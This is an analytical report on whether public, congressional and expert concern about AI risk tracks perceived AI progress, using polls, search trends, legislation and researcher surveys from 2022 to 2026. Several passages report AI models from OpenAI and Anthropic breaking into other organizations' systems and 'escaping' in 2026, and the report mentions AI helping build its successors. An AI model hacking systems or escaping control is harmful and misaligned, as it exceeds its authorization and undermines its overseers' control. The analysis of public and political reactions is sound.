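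These results suggest that warnings from prominent people did little to make the public look for information about extinction. Still, a term charted alone always peaks at 100, so "AI extinction" was presumably charted with a more popular term, which could hide a modest rise after each warning. Frightened people might also have searched for Hinton's name or asked whether AI will kill everyone, and neither would count as a search for "AI extinction".

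The timing of the rise in searches for regulation is more informative. It came in the same month as GPT-5's release, when many commentators were saying that progress had slowed. If attention depended mainly on perceived progress, these searches should have been falling. Instead, an incident seems to have raised them, as the incident account predicts. But this is only one episode, and Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organizations that want campaigners to talk about children and jobs rather than extinction. The break-ins of 2026 would be a useful second case, but there seems to be no published analysis of searches during them.

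### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The poll for *The Argument* shows how far worry and priorities can differ. Jain reports that the magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not list AI. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

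| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity (2 out of 27) made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The difference is small enough to be due to chance or rounding, so expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter considered AI a top issue.

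The table also shows that about two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not say extinction was likely. They must have had other reasons, such as jobs, children or electricity prices. Campaigners who persuaded more people that extinction is likely might therefore gain very few votes.

Jain thinks this is because the danger remains theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which he considers the two most exposed to AI. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

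Other explanations are possible. The published figures give no date for the extinction, and someone who expects it in three hundred years has little reason to vote on it now. Others may believe that no government could prevent it. In both cases the worry would be genuine but have no political effect. Some people may have called extinction "likely" without thinking much about it, in which case the 27% overstates how many are worried. The poll can't separate these explanations.

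Trippenbach and colleagues found similarly low salience a year earlier. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents rated AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Salience was low both before GPT-5 and after Mythos Preview, but the questions and samples differed too much to show whether it rose slightly in between.

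The same team tried to find out which concerns would make people act. In October 2025 it showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 about AI, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. This method only ranks messages against each other, so even a persuasive message can come last. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message sharply lowered the average for mental health. But the result agrees with the poll for *The Argument*, in which most of the few voters who prioritized AI did not expect extinction.

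### Why an open question may hide concern about AI

In its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In February 2026, AI was not among the most common answers, which were government and political leadership (29%), immigration (20%), the economy in general (11%) and inflation or high prices (8%) (*Government, immigration top Americans' concerns*, 2026).

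Answers to Gallup's question can change quickly. The share naming immigration was 19% in December, fell to 10% in January and doubled to 20% in February. If AI became the main story in the news, its share could presumably rise as fast. For now the question is poorly suited to studying AI, because too few people name it. If 2% of a sample of 1,000 did, that would be 20 people, and six more would look like an increase of nearly a third.

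Surveys could also count concern about AI under another heading. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "the economy", and someone angry that Washington has failed to regulate it might answer "government". Answering "government" has become strongly partisan. Gallup found that Democrats named it much more often than independents (24%) or Republicans (19%). A Democrat who distrusts President Trump on AI probably distrusts him on other things too, and has little reason to mention AI in particular.

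### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came after the summer's break-ins and the release of GPT-6 Astra, but before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, although other issues mattered more. Large majorities opposed building one in their community, and most voters thought AI did more harm than good.

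The exit poll doesn't show that the salience of AI rose sharply over the summer, even though over half is far more than the 6% who had named AI as a priority five months earlier. Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, while those in the earlier poll could pick only two as the most important. The exit poll also asked about data centres rather than AI, and data centres are large local buildings that a council might be able to block.

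Opposition to data centres was evidently common in both parties. Most opponents overall backed Democrats, but most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre near them and still voted for Republicans. The issue may have mattered more in close races. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns, but the exit poll does not show how many votes this gained them.

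It is debatable whether dislike of data centres counts as concern about AI. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, treats this dislike and the fear of extinction as separate kinds of opposition. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to having a data centre nearby, so attitudes to AI and to data centres are at least connected. But its polling earlier in the year linked opposition to data centres with their effects on the environment and local resources. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centres rose but general unease about AI did not.

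Companies build data centres according to how much computing power they expect to need, so construction could continue for years after the public had decided that AI was no longer improving. Local opposition would then have no obvious reason to fade.

### How quickly each measure reacts and fades

Searches seem to respond most to sudden advances in AI. They surged as soon as ChatGPT appeared, while much of the news coverage came a month or two later. Voters' priorities respond least. After three and a half years of advances, including Mythos Preview only weeks earlier, 6% of registered voters ranked AI among their top two issues.

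Searches probably fade fastest too, because people stop searching once they have satisfied their curiosity, while a newspaper that has assigned reporters to AI will keep publishing stories about it. This is a guess, since no published study seems to follow searches for months after an event. The best evidence of fading comes from news about particular topics, such as the coverage of chatbot launches, which peaked for about two weeks in February 2023.

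Only 6% of voters ranked AI highly in *The Argument*'s poll, so the share has plenty of room to rise but almost none to fall. Small shares also have small margins of error. If *The Argument* repeated its question with a sample of the same size, and weighting widened the margins as much as in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, an increase to 8% would be too large to attribute to chance. The question would therefore be good for detecting a rise in salience after a jump in perceived AI progress, but nearly useless for detecting a loss of interest during a lull.

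## Activity in Congress and other governments

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, but lawmakers can act on it anyway, and their hearings, bills and laws leave a dated record. Most counts of this activity include every AI topic, from military software to fake pornography, so they can rise while interest in catastrophic risk falls.

### Counts of all AI activity

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* and DU-CAID, a project that separates "core" bills, meant to govern AI, from bills that merely use it, also provide counts for state legislatures. The second row's figures for state laws in 2023 and 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

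| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings (Stanford HAI) | 18 | 131 | | 102 |
| State AI laws enacted (Stanford HAI) | | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| State AI bills introduced (MultiState) | | under 200 | 634 | 1,208 |
| State AI laws enacted (MultiState) | | | 99 | 144 |
| Core state AI bills introduced (DU-CAID) | 64 | 328 | | 657 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in 2023, when AI seemed to be advancing rapidly but the best ECI score was hardly moving. It was 22% lower in 2025 than in 2023, although actual progress was much faster. Both were the first year of a new Congress, so the electoral calendar doesn't explain the difference. Congress evidently did not respond to actual progress. The figures fit perceived progress better, but they would also fit a surge of curiosity in 2023 that later partly faded.

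Some of the growth would probably have happened without ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that AI came up more than three times as often in legislation and official reports in the 2019–20 Congress as in the previous one. The 2026 edition has no yearly counts of mentions in the Congressional Record or of federal bills introduced, so the hearing counts are the best guide to activity in Congress since 2022.

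Laws are a poor measure of concern in Congress because nearly all bills fail. Rogers (2025), writing for a company that tracks legislation, reports that 274 of the 11,815 bills of all kinds introduced in 2025 succeeded (2.3%). *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, lists only one AI bill enacted by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent.

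The number of federal AI regulations can be a misleading measure of concern about AI risk, because part of its increase came from the government loosening its rules. Stanford HAI records 58 in 2025, up from one in 2016, but 28 of the 58 came from the Executive Office of the President, including President Trump's order to remove "barriers" to AI.

### How much of it concerns catastrophe

Stanford HAI sorts witnesses into twelve subjects. General governance (113 witnesses since 2017) and national security (74) are the largest, and there is no category for catastrophe or loss of control.

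*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online essay, informally assessed how seriously members of Congress take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Its author used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no clear split by party. Some of those 20, including the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, discussed only the danger of China developing AGI first. The author warns that the scores are subjective, and members may hold views they haven't voiced. Even if the true number were twice as large, it would be under a tenth of Congress.

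The titles of congressional hearings are a poor measure of concern about AI risk. Two hearings in 2025 had titles that suggested competition with China, but their content differed. In May, a Senate committee held "Winning the AI Race", where Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risk. In June, a House committee held "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Republican Representative Dusty Johnson saying that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members.

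### The main steps and what preceded them

The table lists the most likely cause of each main step and the delay between the two. Several of these judgements are uncertain, for reasons given below.

| Step | Date | Likeliest cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman testifies to the Senate | May 2023 | GPT-4 and the warnings after it | 9 weeks after GPT-4 |
| Senate Insight Forums | September–December 2023 | The same | 6 to 9 months |
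| Senate roadmap | May 2024 | The forums | 5 months after the last one |
| Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | January 2025 | Change of administration | Same day |
| Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | July 2025 | Opposition from the states | No trigger in AI itself |
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill | September 2025 | The sponsors' earlier work | About 2 years |
| Order on voluntary review of models | June 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 2 months |
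| Sanders announces a ban on superintelligence | 3 September 2026 | The break-ins | 6 weeks after OpenAI's admission |
| Hawley investigates OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | The break-ins, then a researcher's warning | 7 weeks, then days |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Break-ins, executives' warnings and the coming election | 10 weeks after OpenAI's admission |
| Push to restrict chip exports | November 2026 | A scandal at Nvidia | Weeks |

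### From Altman's testimony to the roadmap

OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. GPT-4 had been released nine weeks before the hearing, and Geoffrey Hinton had begun his public warnings about two weeks before it. We therefore can't use the hearing to separate the effect of the jump in AI capabilities from the effect of warnings by prominent figures.

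Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, followed with three private briefings for all senators and nine closed "Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and campaigners. He was thinking about competition from the beginning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying in June 2023 that "innovation must be our north star". Only one of the nine forums was about safeguarding against AI's risks.

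In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group turned the discussions into a policy roadmap listing areas where it saw agreement. By then, Gallup's measure of net harm had fallen nine points from its 2023 level. The earlier research on issue attention would predict this delay. The roadmap did not lead to quick legislation. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported in June that Congress had fast-tracked none of its members' several proposals to control advanced AI.

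Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* claims that Congress then paid little attention to AI until Mythos in 2026. That can't be true of AI as a whole, given the 102 witnesses in 2025, but it may be true of the Senate's interest in the most dangerous systems.

### 2025: competition, state laws and a lull

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. He revoked Biden's order on AI safety within hours, and three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The change of administration can explain the revocation, but R1 can't, because the Republican platform had promised it the previous July.

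R1 probably strengthened the argument for fewer rules. At the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to regulate as Europe does. R Street, a think tank whose fellow Adam Thierer testified in the House that month, wrote that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress. An apparent leap by a Chinese company thus seems to have made politicians less willing to slow AI down, so the effect of a leap on officials may depend on which country makes it.

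A fight over whether Congress should preempt (override) state AI laws took up much of the year. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) describes two failed attempts, one in the budget law and one in the annual defence law. The Senate removed the first, a ten-year ban on state regulation, in July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws. The dispute continued through both the excitement over R1 and the disappointment with GPT-5, so neither explains it well. Industry wanted a single national rule, and state politicians wanted to keep their powers. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida's Republican governor and California's Democratic governor both objected to the December order.

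GPT-5's disappointing release did not stop Congress from discussing AI. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four AI hearings in the week of 22 September, six weeks after the launch. At the end of that month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control. The two had already proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, so they may not have been put off by a few weeks of commentary about a slowdown. Their bill is therefore stronger evidence about committed legislators than about Congress as a whole.

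Other activity that autumn concerned chatbot companions. Stanford HAI dates the renewed scrutiny of them from late August, after a widely reported teenage suicide. The same incident seems to have prompted searches for AI regulation, and it was unrelated to whether models were improving.

### 2026: officials notice a jump

Mythos Preview is the clearest case in which a jump in AI capabilities changed what the government did. On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced it, House members met quietly to discuss AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, on the website of Representative Min's office, describes talk of destruction and questions about chatbots handling government data and AI's energy use. By early May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the administration was considering whether to require companies to get clearance before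 releasing some advanced models. One official compared the idea to drug approval.

In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and they call the whole expansion of oversight unprecedented. The administration had spent a year removing rules, then reversed itself in about two months. This happened before the summer's break-ins and without a change of party.

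The Annenberg panel found no rise in general unease over nearly the same period. Officials could get briefings on what Mythos Preview could do to computer networks, and they reacted to a jump in capability that most of the public had barely noticed. The idea that concern follows perceived progress therefore fits officials better than voters in this case. But the officials mostly feared cyberattacks, so their reaction isn't good evidence of worry about extinction.

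The campaign against state regulation of AI continued after Mythos. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a proposal from members of both parties in early June.

### Break-ins, a resignation and an accord

Bills on AI security followed the Hugging Face break-in so quickly that it probably didn't prompt all of them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test advanced models before deployment. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion only five days before Warner introduced his bill, and bills usually take longer than that to write, so drafting had probably started before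 the incident. The break-in may still have affected when members introduced these bills and how much attention they got.

Later steps are easier to connect to the break-ins. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter requesting immediate hearings with the heads of AI companies because their models had hacked other organizations. In early September ten House members from both parties cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. Congress usually leaves Washington in August, which may explain part of the delay.

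A warning then set off a much larger burst of activity. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals that week. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the hacking. Both were asking about the July incident, so Coxon's warning seems to explain when they acted but not what they asked about.

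Cruz, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Senate Republican leader John Thune also began negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks. Sources close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This is the best evidence that a cue can move Congress within days. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the bill "revived", so the senators were returning to an older idea.

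Relying on politicians' own explanations for what they do is risky. Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, while MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that his office cited the break-ins as the reason for it. The following week, after quoting Coxon's statement, Sanders said "that is why" he would soon introduce the bill, according to Common Dreams. He had already announced it before Coxon spoke, so an analyst who had only Sanders' later explanation would have credited the wrong event.

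Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" nine days earlier, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

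On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies nonetheless signed what he called an accord on "Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* connects the companies' promise to "self-police" with the news about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The break-ins and the executives' own calls for a slower pace made doing nothing awkward five weeks before an election. A voluntary agreement let Trump respond without accepting the regulation he had just rejected. This is a guess about his motives, but it explains the accord's form better than a sudden fear of AI does.

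Congress left for the election without passing a law on AI. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* reports that about one in five members has household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, a possible obstacle to legislation. However, some heavily invested members support stronger rules, and most bills would have failed anyway because Congress had only a few weeks in session.

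### Lobbying and the midterms

Industry has become much more prominent in Congress since ChatGPT's release. Its share of hearing witnesses rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35% to 10%. Committees might be giving in to lobbyists or inviting the people who know most about the newest systems.

Companies also lobby against each other, so lobbying doesn't predict a single direction. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes two opposing groups. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, got half of its $80 million from Anthropic. The groups' midterm records in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* look like a clear win for Leading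 the Future.

| | Spent | Candidates backed | Elected | Share elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help, and officials had not yet called two of its races. In the best-known direct contest, a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. The other side spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Spending seems to be a poor predictor of the result in both cases.

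The election could increase activity on AI in Congress regardless of what people think about AI. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they will choose hearing topics and can subpoena companies close to Trump. If the number of AI witnesses rises in 2027, party control will be enough to explain it. Passing laws will be harder because Trump can veto them, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

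November was also an early test of whether Congress would respond to the METR report on Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly after incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her Frontier Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. That provision is timely given METR's report, but neither the order of events nor the press coverage shows that the report prompted it. Her new version would also override only state laws weaker than its own rules, which suggests that the election had improved her bargaining position.

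In the strongest legislative push that month, members of both parties tried to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill. They were responding to a corporate scandal, not to AI progress or an AI accident, but a count of AI bills would include their proposals.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a list of the investigations that members have promised. On 1 December, two of the four latest entries were about Nvidia, one was about Google's treatment of schools, and one was about technology companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security. None was about AI mathematics or self-improvement. Eleven days after the proof may be too soon to see an effect, but so far the advance, which stunned specialists, has not displaced the subjects Congress was already pursuing.

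### International summits and the EU

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to address existential risks, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes. He had announced it in June, less than three months after GPT-4's release and days after AI company heads signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. The attending countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

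By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis had shifted away from safety. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. France had named the event the AI Action Summit the previous year, before R1 and Trump's election, so neither can explain the new emphasis, though Trump's election does explain Vance's speech. India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Host governments seem to have lost interest in catastrophe while actual progress was accelerating. Reports of a scaling wall came too late to have started the change.

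The European Union has also delayed part of its AI Act. Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026. A National Law Review article from July 2026 gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement became law days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, so it was hardly a response to new alarm. The GPT-5 lull doesn't explain it well either, because dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year delay a month before GPT-5 came out. They feared losing ground to American rivals, and the technical standards for complying weren't ready.

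The delay is weak evidence of how concerned legislators are about catastrophe, because the high-risk duties mainly deal with discrimination and product safety. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, five days before GPT-5's release. Legislators had agreed on those duties in 2023, so a lull two years later would not have stopped them automatically.

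### Laws that outlast attention

State legislatures kept passing AI laws while public concern was falling. Stanford HAI's count of these laws rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024, although Gallup and YouGov both found less worry about AI in 2024 than in 2023. Legislators often spend a year or more on a bill, so some of the 2024 laws were probably responses to the alarm of 2023.

The later growth is less impressive than it looks. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that four states, including Texas, hold regular sessions only every other year, so more legislatures met in 2025 than in 2024. The share of bills that became law fell from 16% to 12%. Some of the laws protect AI from regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for instance, limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers.

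A loss of interest can stop new laws without ending existing ones. Stanford HAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 330 state laws on AI. If every state had stopped passing such laws in 2026, the yearly count would have dropped to zero, but nearly all 330 would have remained in force, because ending a law generally takes a new vote. Colorado, for example, passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024. By 2025 its legislators wanted to narrow it, but they couldn't agree on how, so they postponed its main duties until mid-2026 and left the law in place.

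California's law on catastrophic risk took longer to pass. In 2024 the legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener aimed largely at existential risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A report that Newsom commissioned warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms". Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 that September, seven weeks after the disappointment with GPT-5. Large developers must now publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, even if voters stop thinking about AI. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

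Presidential action is much easier to undo. Biden's safety order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump's administration withdrew a Biden rule on exporting AI chips four months after its publication. The White House accord of September 2026 is even less protected, because the companies that signed it can stop complying without a repeal.

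## Surveys and public statements of AI experts

AI researchers almost certainly heard the reports in November 2024 that AI progress had stalled, while many Americans may not have, so researchers' views are a better test of whether concern falls when progress seems to slow. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The 2022 survey came a few months before ChatGPT, the 2023 one seven months after GPT-4, and the latest in December 2024, a month after those reports.

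### Arrival dates and risk

In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows when researchers thought the chance of this would reach 50%, and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most of the 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

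| | Mid-2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom AI Impacts invited | Authors at two conferences | Authors at six conferences and journals | Authors at the same six |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| People in the analysis | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% year for high-level machine intelligence | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% year for automating every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
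| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The dates themselves deserve little trust. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet in 2024 researchers predicted that the second milestone would come 56 years after the first. Expert forecasts also haven't moved steadily earlier over the long run. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier, smaller poll, about the same as today's forecast, while AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016. But the answers can still show a change in opinion if the question's wording stays the same, and both dates moved earlier in both periods.

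AI researchers' timelines shifted most between 2022 and 2023, when they first saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence came 12 years closer, but their median estimate of the risk did not change. On another question, the mean probability they gave to such machines having an extremely bad long-run effect apparently fell from 14% to 9%, according to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the 2023 survey. Americans' general unease about AI rose by 14 points in roughly the same period. Researchers seem to have concluded from the new models that powerful AI would come sooner, but not that it would be more dangerous.

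The pattern almost reversed in the next period. By December 2024 the predicted date had moved only five years closer, but the median risk estimate had doubled. YouGov found public worry about extinction at its lowest at the same time, so if a perceived slowdown reassured the public, it did not have the same effect on researchers.

Researchers may not have perceived a slowdown, since people who read technical papers knew that reasoning models were still improving quickly. Their answers in 2024 therefore fit the idea that concern follows progress as researchers themselves perceived it. Their answers in 2023 don't fit, because they clearly noticed the jump in AI progress but their estimate of the risk did not change.

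The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump that far when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51%, just enough to move the median. The mean rose by only 2.1 points.

In 2023, 1,321 people answered this version of the question. In 2024, 1,489 answered one of three versions, and perhaps half of them saw this one. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, so 23 points is a plausible standard deviation. The standard error of the difference between the two means would then be about 1.1 points, which makes the 2.1-point rise borderline statistically significant.

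### Why dates and risk can come apart

It is less odd than it seems that researchers' dates moved so much more than their estimates of risk. The chance of a catastrophe before some deadline is roughly

P(dangerous AI arrives before the deadline) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives).

AI Impacts' main question has no deadline. If someone is already nearly sure that such AI will arrive eventually, learning that it will come in 2042 rather than 2047 barely changes their estimate of whether it will arrive. Their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome if it does arrive might rise a little, because there would be less time to prepare.

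AI progress should affect warnings about the next few years much more than estimates with no time limit. For example, a researcher might think dangerous AI would have a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, and raise the chance of its arriving within ten years from 20% to 60%. Their estimate of the ten-year risk would then rise from 4% to 12%, even though they consider the technology just as dangerous as before. The warnings of 2026 were mostly about the next few years.

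### Who answers, and who enters the field

AI Impacts surveys different people each time, so its averages can change even if nobody changes their mind. The response rate fell by a third between the last two surveys. Suppose 45% of researchers in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more, and they were as likely to reply as everyone else. If nobody then changed their mind, but 11.3% of this worried group and 8.9% of the others replied in 2024, the overall response rate would be 10%, and 51% of respondents would come from the worried group. A difference in response rates this small could account for the whole doubling of the median.

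AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such bias was small in 2023. The invitation didn't mention risk, AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced that figure. This is good evidence against the claim that only worried people reply, but it is less helpful for explaining the rise in 2024, when the response rate was lower and a small imbalance in who replied would have been enough to cause the rise.

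Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. This may well inflate their estimates, but the question's wording was almost the same in each survey, so it is a poor explanation for a change between surveys.

The field has also changed. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published, so each survey includes newcomers, and those who took up AI after ChatGPT may have done so because they already expected it to transform the world. Leading AI companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts recruits from, so their staff are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a mission to avoid catastrophe and attracted many employees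 who shared it. If worried researchers move to companies that publish little, surveys of published authors will understate how worried the field is.

### Other surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026, after Mythos Preview but before the summer's break-ins. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

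In these answers, expecting faster progress doesn't appear to go with expecting more harm. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Yet superforecasters thought major harm slightly more likely than the experts did. This may be because the threshold for major harm was only 50 deaths, which ordinary accidents or a cyberattack could cause without any great advance in AI.

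Wording is also a problem here. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to guess what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average guess was 23%. The institute's report, *Introducing LEAP*, drew criticism for presenting this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, soon after the disappointment with GPT-5. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe (over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if nothing changed. The study has no results from before GPT-5 for comparison, so concern may have fallen, but it was still high.

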